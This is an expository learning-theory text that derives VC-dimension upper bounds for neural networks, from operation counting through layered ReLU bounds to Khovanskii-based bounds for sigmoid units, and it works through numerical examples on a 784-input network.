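Suppose that a program receives the $W$ parameters and an input and returns the label 0 or 1. It may add, subtract, multiply and divide real numbers exactly, and it may compare two numbers and jump to another line depending on the result. Each of these operations counts as one step, and so does returning the label. If no run takes more than $t$ steps, Theorem 2.3 of Goldberg and Jerrum states that $V = O(Wt)$. Theorem 8.4 of Anthony and Bartlett gives the constants:

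$$V \le 4W(t+2).$$

The program may contain loops. The bound depends on the number of steps in the longest run, not on the program's length. It doesn't depend directly on the number of input coordinates, though reading more inputs usually takes more steps.

The proof converts the program into a formula and bounds $D$ and $s$.

Start with the degree. For a fixed input the parameters are the only variables, and every number that the program computes is a quotient $P/Q$ of two polynomials in them. Call the larger of the degrees of $P$ and $Q$ the degree of the quotient. A parameter has degree 1, and an input or a constant has degree 0. Adding two quotients gives

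$$\frac{P_1}{Q_1} + \frac{P_2}{Q_2} = \frac{P_1Q_2 + P_2Q_1}{Q_1Q_2},$$

whose degree is at most the sum of the two degrees, and the same is true of subtraction, multiplication and division. Each arithmetic step therefore at most doubles the highest degree so far. Repeated squaring does double it every time: three multiplications turn $a$ into $a^8$.

Comparing two numbers means finding the sign of their difference $P/Q$, which is also the sign of the polynomial $PQ$. A run that makes a comparison and returns a label has at most $t - 2$ steps for arithmetic, so the numbers it compares have degree at most $2^{t-2}$. Their difference has degree at most $2^{t-1}$, and $PQ$ has degree at most $2^t$, so $D \le 2^t$.

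(Both published proofs define the degree of $P/Q$ as the sum of the degrees of $P$ and $Q$, and say that an arithmetic step at most adds the degrees of the two numbers. That isn't quite right. Under this definition $1/a$ and $1/b$ have degree 1 each, while their sum $(a+b)/(ab)$ has degree 3. Using the larger degree instead repairs the argument, and the theorem is unaffected.)

Next we count the comparisons. Two runs of the program can diverge only at a comparison, which has two outcomes, so all possible runs form a tree that forks at each comparison. A run contains at most $t - 1$ comparisons, because its last step returns the label. The tree therefore contains at most $1 + 2 + 4 + \cdots + 2^{t-2} = 2^{t-1} - 1$ comparisons. Each comparison may need two tests of the form $p \ge 0$, as an equality does, so $s < 2^t$.

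The tree is already a formula of the right kind. The label is 1 if the run follows one of the paths that end in 1, and it follows a given path if every comparison on that path has the required outcome. This is an *or* of *and*s of polynomial tests, so the sign-pattern theorem applies:

$$V \le 2W\log_2(12 \cdot 2^t \cdot 2^t) = 2W(2t + \log_2 12) < 4W(t+2).$$

The degree and the number of polynomials may both be exponential in $t$, but they appear only inside the logarithm, where each contributes $t$.

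The four-weight network shows how loose these bounds are. Its program multiplies $x$ by $w_1$ and compares the result with zero, does the same with $w_2$, multiplies by $w_3$ and by $w_4$, adds the two products, compares the sum with zero and returns the label. That is nine steps, so $V \le 4 \times 4 \times 11 = 176$. The explicit formula gave 55, and the true VC dimension is 2. The proof allows for polynomials of degree 512 and 255 comparisons, while this program has degree 2 and a tree with seven comparisons.

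One can read the theorem as a limit on how fast a program can get information out of a real number. A parameter may have infinitely many digits, but a program that runs for $t$ steps can use it to store at most about $4t$ labels. Goldberg and Jerrum conclude that if the time a class of classifiers takes to label an input grows only polynomially with the number of parameters and inputs, then so do the VC dimension and the number of examples needed to learn. Finding parameters that fit those examples may still take an impractical amount of computation.

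The theorem also applies to classes that would be tedious to write out as formulas. In one of Goldberg and Jerrum's applications, the inputs are polygons, and the classifier accepts a polygon if every point of it is within a distance $r$ of some point of a stored polygon, and vice versa. A known algorithm checks this condition in polynomial time, so the VC dimension is polynomial in the number of corners.

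### Counting the operations in a real network

To apply the theorem to a network, we write its evaluation as a program, count the steps in the longest run, and substitute that count as $t$ in $4W(t+2)$. The count for the network with 784 inputs, 100 ReLU units and one threshold output is as follows.

| Part of the program | Multiplications | Additions | Comparisons | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
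| 100 ReLU units | 78,400 | 78,400 | 100 | 156,900 |
| Output unit | 100 | 100 | 1 | 201 |
| Returning the label | | | | 1 |
| Total | 78,500 | 78,500 | 101 | 157,102 |

A ReLU needs only one comparison, since the program either keeps the sum or replaces it with zero. With $W = 78{,}601$ the theorem gives

$$V \le 4 \times 78{,}601 \times 157{,}104 \approx 4.9 \times 10^{10}.$$

This bound is about 628,000 times the number of parameters, and 3,000 times the 16.4 million that follows from writing the formula out. Even the crude argument from storage gives a much smaller bound: with 32-bit weights, $V$ is at most $32 \times 78{,}601$, or about 2.5 million.

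Nearly all the excess comes from the arithmetic. The proof charges for every multiplication and addition as if it doubled the degree, whereas the 157,000 of them in this network only produce polynomials of degree 2. If the degree is known, it is better to count only the comparisons. With at most $c$ comparisons in any run and polynomials of degree at most $D$, the same proof gives

$$V \le 2W\left(c + 1 + \log_2(12D)\right).$$

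For $c = 101$ and $D = 2$ this is 16.8 million, nearly as good as the explicit formula.

The table also shows what happens in general. A unit with $n$ weights and a bias has $n+1$ parameters and takes $n$ multiplications, $n$ additions and one comparison. If every unit has a bias, then, $t = 2W - U + 1$, and since $U$ is at least 1,

$$V \le 4W(2W - U + 3) \le 8W^2 + 8W.$$

The VC dimension of a ReLU network is $O(W^2)$ for any depth and any pattern of connections, as long as each weight is used once per input. Counting operations gives the same bound for threshold networks, but this is weaker than Baum and Haussler's bound, which is of order $W$ times a logarithm.

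Other piecewise polynomial activations add only a few steps per unit. If the function has $p$ pieces, a program can find the right piece with about $\log_2 p$ comparisons by repeatedly halving the range, and evaluating a polynomial of degree $\ell$ takes on the order of $\ell$ more steps. This leads to a bound of order $W(W + U\ell\log_2 p)$ for networks of $U$ such units (Anthony and Bartlett, Theorem 8.7). Division is also allowed, which covers a smooth step function suggested by Goldberg and Jerrum that looks much like the sigmoid and equals $1 - 1/(2u+2)$ for $u \ge 0$ and $1/(2-2u)$ for $u \le 0$. It takes at most four more steps than a ReLU, so using it for all 100 hidden units would raise the bound for the running example by only a quarter of one per cent.

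Replacing the modified sigmoid $s$ with a lookup table also makes the two-unit network's VC dimension finite. A table accurate to $2^{-30}$, about one part in a billion, needs $2^{29}$ constant pieces, and finding the right one takes 29 comparisons. The network then has five parameters and takes 66 steps, so its VC dimension is at most 1,360. With $s$ itself the VC dimension is infinite, and the excess over 1,360 comes entirely from differences of less than a billionth between $s$ and the table.

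### Operations that do not count as one step

The theorem only covers programs made of the four arithmetic operations and comparisons. A real computer can also evaluate a sine or round a number down in one instruction, so we now consider what would happen if these counted as single steps.

If taking a sine counted as one step, a program could compute any function in the sine class in four steps, by multiplying $a$ by $x$, taking the sine, comparing it with zero and returning the label. The bound would then be $4 \times 1 \times 6 = 24$, but the VC dimension of the class is infinite.

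A one-step floor function, $\lfloor u \rfloor$, is just as bad. Let the parameter be $a = 0.b_1b_2b_3\ldots$ in binary. For the input $x = 2^i$, the whole number $\lfloor ax \rfloor$ has $b_i$ as its last binary digit, so

$$\lfloor ax \rfloor - 2\lfloor ax/2 \rfloor = b_i.$$

A program that returns this digit as the label takes eight steps, so the theorem would limit its VC dimension to 40. But the program shatters $2, 4, \ldots, 2^m$ for every $m$, because the digits of $a$ can be anything. Anthony and Bartlett consider the case where the input is the position $i$ instead of the power $2^i$. The program must then compute $2^i$, which takes about $\log_2 i$ steps by repeated squaring. The VC dimension is then finite for programs of a given length, but it grows exponentially with the number of steps. The theorem also implies that rounding down a number with $k$ binary digits takes at least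 on the order of $k/\log k$ steps using only the permitted operations.

Allowing the floor function would also make it pointless to count parameters, because one could interleave the digits of a thousand weights into a single real number, count it as one parameter, and recover each weight in a few operations. Without the floor function, recovering the weights takes a number of operations proportional to the number of digits, so lowering the parameter count $W$ in this way raises the operation count $t$.

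The proof fails if the computation includes even one exponential step, because $e^a$ is not a quotient of polynomials in $a$ and so has no degree to double. But the exponential alone doesn't make the VC dimension infinite, and the construction of Cheng and colleagues also needs the rounding. Goldberg and Jerrum's result didn't cover networks of standard sigmoid units, and they listed the one-step exponential as an open problem. Angus Macintyre and Sontag had already used results from logic to show that the VC dimension of such networks is finite, but they gave no explicit bound.

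### Networks that reuse their weights

The $O(W^2)$ bound for ReLU networks assumes one multiplication and one addition per weight, but many networks use the same weight several times. A convolutional layer, for instance, applies one small set of weights (a filter) at every position in an image.

Suppose a network applies one 5 by 5 filter with a bias at each of the $24 \times 24 = 576$ positions where it fits in a 28 by 28 pixel image. The network passes each result through a ReLU, adds the 576 outputs and a final bias, and thresholds the sum. It has only 27 parameters, but each position takes 51 steps and the whole run takes 29,954. The theorem gives $V \le 4 \times 27 \times 29{,}956$, or about 3.2 million. For a network with 27 parameters and no weight sharing, the bound $8W^2 + 8W$ is 6,048.

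Counting the comparisons gives a much smaller bound, about 31,400, because the 577 comparisons are far fewer than the arithmetic operations and the polynomials all have degree 1. This bound is still proportional to the number of positions, so a larger image would raise it even with the same number of parameters.

A *recurrent* network reads a sequence one element at a time, and at each step it uses the same weights to combine the new element with its own previous outputs. A sequence of length $k$ therefore takes about $2Wk$ operations, and the operation-count theorem gives a bound of order $W^2k$. In *Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Koiran and Sontag get a bound of the same order for piecewise polynomial activations by unrolling the network into a feed-forward one with $k$ layers.

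For some activations one can do better by taking into account that all the layers have the same weights:

- If the units apply no activation function at all, the output is a single polynomial in the weights, with degree about $k$. There is only one comparison, at the end, so the sign-pattern theorem gives a bound of order $W\log k$.
- If the activation is a fixed polynomial such as $u^2$, the degree is exponential in $k$, and the bound is of order $Wk$.
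- With threshold units, the state of the network is a list of $U$ zeros and ones, and a fixed table gives the next state for every combination of state and input element. Koiran and Sontag count the possible tables instead of the possible runs, and get a bound of order $WU + W\log(Wk)$. Treating each layer's weights as separate parameters would give $Wk\log(Wk)$.

The VC dimension itself can grow with $k$, not just the upper bound, even though the network never has more than $W$ adjustable numbers. Koiran and Sontag prove that for any sigmoid-shaped activation, including piecewise linear ones, some recurrent networks with $W$ weights have a VC dimension of at least a constant times $Wk$ on sequences of length $k$. If the sequences can be arbitrarily long, no function of $W$ alone bounds the VC dimension, although none of these networks computes a sine or rounds a number down.

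## A sharper bound for ReLU networks, counted layer by layer

The operation-count theorem gave 49 billion for the network with 784 inputs and 100 ReLU units because it allows for the degree doubling at every step, and most steps can't double it. Each of the 78,400 multiplications in the first layer multiplies a weight by an input, and none uses the result of another. The degree rises further only when a weight multiplies something that already depends on other weights, which happens once in each layer after the first. With ReLU units it rises by one each time, so the weighted sums in layer $i$ have degree at most $i$, however many operations the layer contains.

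The explicit formula already uses the low degree and gave 16.4 million, but it counts $2^{100}$ polynomials for the final sum, and only one of them matters for any given weights and input. Bartlett, Meir and Maiorov, in *Almost Linear VC Dimension Bounds for Piecewise Polynomial Networks* (1998), avoided counting the rest by splitting the parameter space into regions, one layer at a time, so that inside each region the network is a single polynomial for each input.

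### Splitting the parameter space

The proof uses the sharper form of Warren's theorem from the section on sign patterns. If $N$ polynomials in $W$ variables have degree at most $D$, and $N \ge W$, then testing whether each polynomial is positive can give at most $2(2eDN/W)^W$ different lists of outcomes.

Fix any $m$ inputs to the running example. The sum that a first-layer unit computes for one of these inputs is a polynomial of degree 1 in the unit's weights and bias. With 100 units and $m$ inputs, that makes $100m$ polynomials in the 78,500 first-layer parameters. Their signs split the parameter space into at most

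$$2\left(\frac{2e \cdot 100m}{78{,}500}\right)^{78{,}500}$$

regions. Within one region, each ReLU unit is either active for a given input or inactive for it, whatever the exact weights. The unit's output is therefore either its sum or zero, and the output unit receives a fixed polynomial of degree 2 in all 78,601 parameters. There are only $m$ of these polynomials, one per input, so the number of labellings that the network can produce within the region is at most

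$$2\left(\frac{2e \cdot 2m}{78{,}601}\right)^{78{,}601}.$$

The product of the two numbers bounds the growth function. This product falls below $2^m$ when $m$ reaches about 1.68 million, so the network shatters no set of that size. At that $m$, the first factor contributes about 13.5 bits per parameter and the second about 7.9, for a total of about 21, compared with 209 from the formula.

For a deeper network, we repeat the argument layer by layer. Suppose the regions so far fix the behaviour of every unit in the first $i-1$ layers on all $m$ inputs. In each region, the sums in layer $i$ are then fixed polynomials, and we split the region according to which side of each breakpoint they fall on. A breakpoint is a place where one piece of the activation function ends and the next begins, and a ReLU has one, at zero. The split fixes the behaviour of layer $i$, so in each new region the sums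 in layer $i+1$ are polynomials as well. After the last hidden layer, the output in each region is one polynomial per input, and we use the theorem to bound the number of sign patterns of these polynomials.

*Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) extends the argument from two possible label values to $C$ by comparing the output with $C-1$ cut-offs. This gives $C-1$ polynomials per input at the last step and leaves the earlier steps unchanged.

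### The theorem, with its constants

Bartlett and colleagues refined this proof in their 2017 paper, where the result is Theorem 6 (it became Theorem 7 in the 2019 journal version). The network has $L$ layers, with $k_i$ units in layer $i$, and a unit may receive connections from any earlier layer. The activation function has $b$ breakpoints and pieces of degree at most $\ell$. Let $W_i$ be the number of parameters in layers 1 to $i$ together. The sums in layer $i$ then have degree at most $1 + (i-1)\ell^{i-1}$, and multiplying the counts for all the layers gives

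$$\Pi(m) \le \prod_{i=1}^{L} 2\left(\frac{2ebm\,k_i\,(1+(i-1)\ell^{i-1})}{W_i}\right)^{W_i}.$$

Two more definitions turn this into a formula for $V$:

$$\bar L = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=1}^{L} W_i, \qquad R = \sum_{i=1}^{L} k_i\left(1+(i-1)\ell^{i-1}\right).$$

$\bar L$ is the *effective depth*. $R$ is the number of units, each weighted by the degree of its sum. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, the product is at most $2^L(2ebRm/\bar LW)^{\bar LW}$. A shattered set of size $V$ has $2^V$ labellings, so with $r = 2ebR$,

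$$2^V \le 2^L\left(\frac{rV}{\bar LW}\right)^{\bar LW}.$$

As in Goldberg and Jerrum's proof, $V$ is on both sides. The value $V = L + \bar LW\log_2(2r\log_2 r)$ is already too large to satisfy the inequality strictly. Inserting it and simplifying leaves the condition $r \ge 4\log_2 r$, which holds from $r = 16$ onwards, and beyond this value of $V$ the left side grows faster than the right. A network with more than two units always has $r > 16$. So

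$$V \le L + \bar LW\,\log_2\!\left(4ebR\,\log_2(2ebR)\right).$$

To use the theorem one needs only the number of units and parameters in each layer. For the running example:

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $W_1$, parameters in layer 1 | $100 \times 785$ | 78,500 |
| $W_2$, parameters in layers 1 and 2 | $78{,}500 + 101$ | 78,601 |
| $\bar LW$, the sum of these | $78{,}500 + 78{,}601$ | 157,101 |
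| $R$, with $\ell = 1$ | $100 \times 1 + 1 \times 2$ | 102 |
| $b$, breakpoints of a ReLU | | 1 |

Putting these in,

$$V \le 2 + 157{,}101 \times \log_2(4e \times 102 \times \log_2(2e \times 102)) \approx 2 + 157{,}101 \times 13.30 \approx 2.09 \text{ million}.$$

This is 27 times the number of parameters. It is higher than the 1.68 million above because the closed formula lumps together two layers of very different sizes, one with 100 units and the other with a single unit.

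The 1998 bound is $2WL\log_2(2eWLbU) + 2WL^2\log_2(\ell+1) + 2L$, which gives 8.9 million for the same network. Most of the difference here arises because its proof drops the division by $W_i$ before solving for $V$. The proof also allows the degree of the sums to grow as $(\ell+1)^{i-1}$, which for ReLU units means doubling in every layer, when the degree actually increases by one. This hardly matters with two layers, but in a deep network it adds a term of order $WL^2$, which the later theorem removes for ReLU units.

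### Why weights near the input count for more

A first-layer weight affects the sums in every layer, so it is a variable in the polynomials of every round of the proof and adds to the exponent each time. An output weight adds to the exponent only once. In general, a parameter in layer $j$ counts $L - j + 1$ times. The effective depth $\bar L$ is the average of this number over all parameters, so it is between 1 and $L$. In the running example, 78,500 parameters count twice and 101 count once, so $\bar L \approx 1.999$.

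The position of a network's weights can therefore affect the bound more than their number. Inserting a layer of ten ReLU units between the 100 units and the output adds only 920 parameters, or 1.2%, but the 78,500 first-layer parameters now count three times, and the bound rises by 55%, to 3.23 million. Putting the ten units in the first layer instead adds 7,860 parameters but raises the bound by only 11%, to 2.33 million.

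These are changes in an upper bound, and the VC dimension may not change in the same way. Bartlett and colleagues say their theorem suggests that weights near the input have a larger effect, and they note that the networks they build to have a large VC dimension do have most of their parameters there.

The method also does much better than operation counting when a layer reuses its weights. The proof counts variables and polynomials, and it makes no difference to it if several units in a layer share the same variables. For the small convolutional network with 27 parameters and 576 filter positions, even counting only the comparisons gave a bound of 31,400. In the layered count, $W_1 = 26$, $W_2 = 27$ and $R = 576 + 2 = 578$, so

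$$V \le 2 + 53 \times \log_2(4e \times 578 \times \log_2(2e \times 578)) \approx 860.$$

The number of positions now appears only inside the logarithm, so doubling it adds about 60 to the bound instead of doubling the bound.

### Threshold units, ReLUs and higher degrees

How the bound depends on depth is determined by the degree of the activation function's pieces. There are three cases.

Threshold units have pieces of degree 0. Within a region their outputs are constants, 0 or 1, so the sums in the next layer depend only on that layer's own parameters. For these units, the theorem defines $W_i$ as the number of parameters in layer $i$ alone, so $\bar L = 1$ at any depth, and $R$ is the number of units. The bound is of order $W\log U$, which is at most $W\log W$. Baum and Haussler's unit-by-unit bound, $2W\log_2(eU)$, has the same order. If the 100 hidden units of the running example were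 threshold units, Baum and Haussler's bound would be 1.27 million and the layered theorem's would be 1.04 million.

For ReLU units and other piecewise linear functions, the pieces have degree 1. The polynomials in layer $i$ still depend on all the earlier parameters, but their degree is only $i$, which has a small logarithm. The bound is of order $\bar LW\log U$, or $WL\log W$ if we ignore how the weights are distributed across layers. *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (2026) uses the theorem to bound how well ReLU networks can learn from noisy data. Its networks have $L$ layers of width $w$, and so of order $Lw^2$ parameters, which gives a VC bound of order $L^2w^2\log(Lw)$. Doubling the depth at fixed width makes this bound roughly four times as large, because the number of parameters also doubles.

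When the activation has pieces of degree 2 or more, as the squared ReLU does, the degree of the sums can grow exponentially with depth. The logarithm of that degree is then proportional to the depth, which adds another factor of $L$ and makes the bound $O(WL^2 + WL\log W)$. *On the Dimension-Free Approximation of Deep Neural Networks for Symmetric Korobov Functions* (2025) applies the layer-by-layer argument to both ReLU and squared ReLU networks, and its bound for squared ReLU has exactly one more power of the depth.

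The next table applies the theorem to the running example and to a deeper network with 784 inputs, nine hidden layers of 100 units each, and one output, for a total of 159,401 parameters.

| Hidden units | Degree $\ell$ | Order of the bound | Two layers | Ten layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0 | $W\log W$ | 1.04 million | 2.69 million |
| ReLU | 1 | $WL\log W$ | 2.09 million | 23.9 million |
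| Squared ReLU | 2 | $WL^2 + WL\log W$ | 2.09 million | 32.3 million |

At two layers, the ReLU and squared ReLU bounds differ by about 0.1%. Huang and Li also note that both are of order $W\log W$ for two-layer networks. At ten layers, the ReLU bound is nine times the threshold bound. The squared ReLU bound is still only 35% above the ReLU bound, because the term in $L^2$ has a small constant and the logarithm in the other term is already large.

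The extra factor of depth appears only when high degree is combined with several pieces. Sakurai's *Tight Bounds for the VC-Dimension of Piecewise Polynomial Networks* obtained similar results independently of the 1998 paper and separated the two effects. If the activation is one polynomial of degree $\ell \ge 2$ with no breakpoints, the output is a single polynomial whose degree is exponential in $L$, and the bound is of order $WL\log \ell$. With breakpoints, each layer needs its own round of splitting, and the later rounds involve polynomials of high degree. In Sakurai's bound for large networks, the degree contributes about $\tfrac{1}{2}WL^2\log_2 \ell$ and the pieces contribute $WL\log_2(pU)$, where $p$ is the number of pieces.

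The same three cases appear in results outside learning theory. A class of networks that can closely approximate many wiggly functions must have a large VC dimension, so an upper bound on the VC dimension limits how good the approximation can be. *A general approximation lower bound in $L^p$ norm* (2022) proves such a limit for functions of several variables that never decrease in any of them. Up to logarithmic factors, the worst error is at least of order $W^{-1/\alpha}$ for threshold networks, $(LW)^{-1/\alpha}$ for piecewise linear ones and $W^{-2/\alpha}$ for higher degrees, where $\alpha$ depends on the number of variables and on how the error is averaged. The theorem therefore allows a deep ReLU network to do better than a shallow one with the same number of weights, but a deep threshold network gains at most logarithmic factors.

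### A bound that ignores the layers

The layered bound grows with depth even if each layer has just one or two units. For such networks it is better to write the whole network as a formula, as we did for the network with four weights. Bartlett and colleagues do this for a general network by taking the units in an order in which each comes after the ones that feed it. Once we know which piece of the activation function each earlier unit is on, the next unit's sum is one polynomial, and a few tests find its piece. The complete formula has fewer than $2(b+2)^U$ tests, of degree at most $\max\{U+1, 2\ell^U\}$. Goldberg and Jerrum's theorem then gives

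$$V \le 2W\log_2\!\left(16e \cdot \max\{U+1,\,2\ell^U\}\cdot(b+2)^U\right),$$

which for a fixed activation function is $O(WU)$. (Anyone who looks this up should know that the paper uses the letter $p$ for the number of breakpoints in the layered theorem and for the number of pieces in this one. A ReLU has $p = 1$ in the first and $p = 2$ in the second.)

For the running example, with $U = 101$, $b = 1$ and $\ell = 1$,

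$$V \le 2 \times 78{,}601 \times \left(\log_2(16e \times 102) + 101\log_2 3\right) \approx 157{,}202 \times (12.1 + 160.1) \approx 27 \text{ million}.$$

This is thirteen times the layered bound. It is also well above the 16.4 million we got by writing out this network's formula, mainly because the general proof allows two tests per unit but a ReLU needs only one.

The $WU$ bound is smaller than the layered one when $U$ is less than about $L\log W$, which means fewer than about $\log W$ units per layer on average. The constants move the crossing point. Consider networks with 784 inputs, 49 hidden layers of equal width and one output unit:

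| ReLU units per hidden layer | Parameters $W$ | Layered bound | $WU$ bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,861 | 1.59 million | 0.63 million |
| 5 | 5,371 | 4.65 million | 4.33 million |
| 6 | 6,733 | 5.80 million | 6.48 million |

So the $WU$ bound is lower for networks with up to five units per layer. For the networks people usually train, which have hundreds or thousands of units per layer, the layered bound is far lower. For activations of higher degree, $WU$ is compared with $WL^2$ and has the smaller order whenever the average width is less than the depth.

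A network has at least as many parameters as units, so $WU$ is never of larger order than the $W^2$ that follows from the operation count. In 1999, Anthony and Bartlett could compare the layered bound only with the $W^2$ bound, which they noted is better when $W$ is small compared with $L^2$. Both older bounds are still used for activations of higher degree. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) takes them from Anthony and Bartlett's book for activations that are powers of a ReLU, and its proof of a limit on approximation uses no other facts about those activations.

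### Activation functions with many pieces

The number of breakpoints $b$ appears only inside the logarithm of the layered bound, so an activation function with many pieces costs little more than a ReLU. Anthony and Bartlett remark that the graph of the sigmoid in their own book is a piecewise linear function with 100 pieces, because they plotted it with 100 line segments. If the 100 hidden units of the running example used this drawn curve as their activation function, $b$ would be 99 and everything else in the calculation would stay the same:

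$$V \le 2 + 157{,}101 \times \log_2(4e \times 99 \times 102 \times \log_2(2e \times 99 \times 102)) \approx 3.26 \text{ million}.$$

That is 56% more than for ReLU units, for a function that looks exactly like the sigmoid when plotted. Each doubling of the number of pieces adds at least $\bar LW = 157{,}101$ to the bound. The bound grows without limit as the function approaches the sigmoid, so this method gives no bound for the sigmoid itself.

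## Networks with exponentials: sigmoid units, softmax and transformers

The proofs so far use the degree of a polynomial to limit its number of zeros. Since $e^a$ has no degree, these proofs fail for a network with even one sigmoid unit.

Exponentials are much better behaved than sines, though. Consider a sum of $q$ exponentials with different rates and non-zero coefficients:

$$f(a) = c_1e^{\lambda_1a} + c_2e^{\lambda_2a} + \cdots + c_qe^{\lambda_qa}.$$

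$f$ has at most $q-1$ zeros, however large the rates are. Dividing $f$ by $e^{\lambda_1a}$ keeps its zeros and turns the first term into a constant. Differentiating then removes the constant and leaves a sum of $q-1$ exponentials. By Rolle's theorem, the derivative of a function has a zero between any two zeros of the function, so $f$ has at most one more zero than this shorter sum. Repeating the step $q-1$ times leaves a single exponential, which has no zeros.

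Askold Khovanskii extended this idea to systems of equations in many variables. Karpinski and Macintyre (1997), in *Polynomial Bounds for VC Dimension of Sigmoidal and General Pfaffian Neural Networks*, used his result to prove the first explicit bound for sigmoid networks. Macintyre and Sontag's earlier finiteness proof, which uses logic, covers far more functions. *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure Has Finite Sample* (2026) treats the general case. Roughly, a structure is o-minimal if any set of real numbers that a formula can describe consists of finitely many points and intervals. The sine function meets this condition on a bounded interval but not on the whole line. The logical argument gives no good bound, however, and to get one we have to count solutions to the equations.

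### Sigmoid units with whole-number inputs

One case needs no new theory. Suppose that the 100 hidden units of the running example are sigmoids and that its inputs are pixel values, whole numbers from 0 to 255. For a fixed image $x$, a hidden unit with weights $w_1, \ldots, w_{784}$ and bias $\theta$ outputs

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}e^{-w_1x_1}\cdots e^{-w_{784}x_{784}}} = \frac{1}{1+a_0\,a_1^{x_1}\cdots a_{784}^{x_{784}}},$$

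where $a_0 = e^{-\theta}$ and $a_j = e^{-w_j}$. We can take the $a$'s as the parameters instead of the weights, and the exponentials disappear. The denominator is a polynomial of degree at most $1 + 784 \times 255 = 199{,}921$. Multiplying the output unit's sum by all 100 denominators, which are positive, leaves a single polynomial of degree about 20 million, and its sign decides the label. The sign-pattern theorem uses only the logarithm of the degree, so

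$$V \le 2 \times 78{,}601 \times \log_2(12 \times 19{,}992{,}101) \approx 4.4 \text{ million}.$$

Anthony and Bartlett credit the substitution to a 1996 paper by Bartlett and Williamson. (Their own Theorem 8.11 would give 3.7 million, but its proof leaves the number of hidden units out of the degree, and clearing the denominators multiplies the degree by that number.)

The trick doesn't work for arbitrary real inputs, because $a^{x}$ is not a polynomial in $a$ when, for example, $x = 0.37$. It also fails for deeper networks, where the inputs to a second-layer unit are the outputs of other sigmoids.

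### Karpinski and Macintyre's replacement for Warren's theorem

Warren's proof first bounds the number of regions in terms of the number of pieces in which the surfaces intersect, then bounds the number of pieces using the degrees of the polynomials. Karpinski and Macintyre noticed that the first step works for any smooth functions, so only the second needs replacing.

Suppose a formula with $s$ smooth functions of the inputs and the $W$ parameters decides the label, and the class shatters $V$ inputs. Substituting these inputs gives $sV$ functions of the parameters alone. The surfaces $g = \varepsilon$ and $g = -\varepsilon$, with a slightly different tiny $\varepsilon$ for each function $g$, divide the parameter space into regions. As in Goldberg and Jerrum's proof, parameter settings that give different labellings lie in different regions, so there are at least $2^V$ regions.

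The shifts also prevent the surfaces from touching or overlapping awkwardly. By Sard's theorem, a standard result of differential topology, almost every choice of shifts makes any $j$ of the surfaces meet in a smooth set of dimension $W - j$ or not at all, and more than $W$ of them never meet. Warren's reduction then applies, and the number of regions is at most the total number of connected pieces in all the intersections. If no intersection has more than $B$ pieces, this gives

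$$2^V \le B\left(\frac{2esV}{W}\right)^{W}, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad V \le 2\log_2 B + (16 + 2\log_2 s)\,W.$$

$B$ does not depend on the number of inputs $V$, because it concerns only systems of at most $W$ equations. For polynomials of degree $D$, Milnor's theorem allows $B = 2(2D)^W$, which gives Goldberg and Jerrum's bound plus about nine for each parameter.

### Khovanskii's bound and the quadratic term

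Khovanskii's theorem supplies $B$ when exponentials are present. Take $r$ equations in $W$ unknowns, each a polynomial of degree at most $D$ in the unknowns and in $q$ exponentials, and suppose that the exponents are linear functions of the unknowns. If the solutions form a smooth set of dimension $k = W - r$ (and the equations are independent at every solution), the number of connected pieces is at most

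$$2^{q(q-1)/2}\; D^r\, S^k\,\bigl((k+1)S - k\bigr)^q, \qquad S = rD + k + 1.$$

For one equation of degree 1 in one unknown and one exponential, the bound is 2, which $e^y = y + 2$ attains. The bound soon becomes very loose as exponentials are added. For an equation with a constant, a multiple of $y$ and ten exponentials, it is $2^{55}$, or about $3.6 \times 10^{16}$, but Rolle's argument shows that there are at most 11 solutions.

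Most of this comes from the factor $2^{q(q-1)/2}$. Khovanskii removes one exponential at a time, as we did above, but in general each removal adds an equation and roughly doubles the degree for the next step. Multiplying $1, 2, 4, \ldots, 2^{q-1}$ gives $2^{q(q-1)/2}$, whose logarithm is quadratic in the number of exponentials $q$.

The theorem requires linear exponents, and a network with two layers of sigmoids violates this. If one unit outputs $u_1 = \sigma(w_1x)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, and the next outputs $u_2 = \sigma(w_2u_1)$, then the second exponent is $-w_2\sigma(w_1x)$. Karpinski and Macintyre solve this by treating the intermediate results as extra unknowns:

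$$z_1 = w_1x, \qquad u_1(1+e^{-z_1}) = 1, \qquad z_2 = w_2u_1, \qquad u_2(1+e^{-z_2}) = 1.$$

Each exponent is now a single unknown, and the equations have degree at most 2. We have added four unknowns and four equations, and the weights determine the new unknowns uniquely, so the solution set has the same dimension and number of pieces as before.

The proof handles up to $W$ equations at once, each for a different input, and each equation needs its own copy of every intermediate result. A network with $U$ units therefore contributes up to $q = WU$ exponentials. Substituting this into $2\log_2 B$ gives a term of about $(WU)^2$, which is much larger than the other terms in the bound.

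The method also applies to other *Pfaffian* functions, which belong to a finite chain where each function's derivatives are polynomials in the variables, the function itself and the earlier functions in the chain. The sigmoid is Pfaffian because its derivative is $\sigma - \sigma^2$, and tanh is Pfaffian too. The arctangent needs a chain of two functions, which doubles $q$ and makes the leading term four times as large.

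### The bounds in usable form

Anthony and Bartlett's Theorem 8.13 covers feed-forward networks with sigmoid hidden units and a threshold output:

$$V \le (WU)^2 + 11\,WU\log_2(18\,WU^2).$$

For the running example with sigmoid units, $WU = 78{,}601 \times 101 = 7{,}938{,}701$, so

$$V \le 6.30 \times 10^{13} + 0.0003 \times 10^{13} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{13}.$$

The bound of 63 trillion is about 800 million per parameter. For the same network, the bound was 3.26 million with the 100-segment approximation of the sigmoid, and it is 4.4 million with the true sigmoid and whole-number pixels. Nearly all of the 63 trillion therefore comes from requiring the proof to cover an exact exponential on arbitrary real inputs.

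The operation-count theorem has a counterpart too. Suppose that a program may also evaluate $e^a$ in one step, that no run takes more than $t$ steps, and that at most $q$ of these are exponentials. Theorem 8.14 of Anthony and Bartlett gives

$$V \le \bigl(W(q+1)\bigr)^2 + 11\,W(q+1)\bigl(t + \log_2(9W(q+1))\bigr).$$

If we know only $t$, the theorem gives $V \le t^2W(W + 19\log_2(9W))$. This bound settles the question about one-step exponentials that Goldberg and Jerrum left open.

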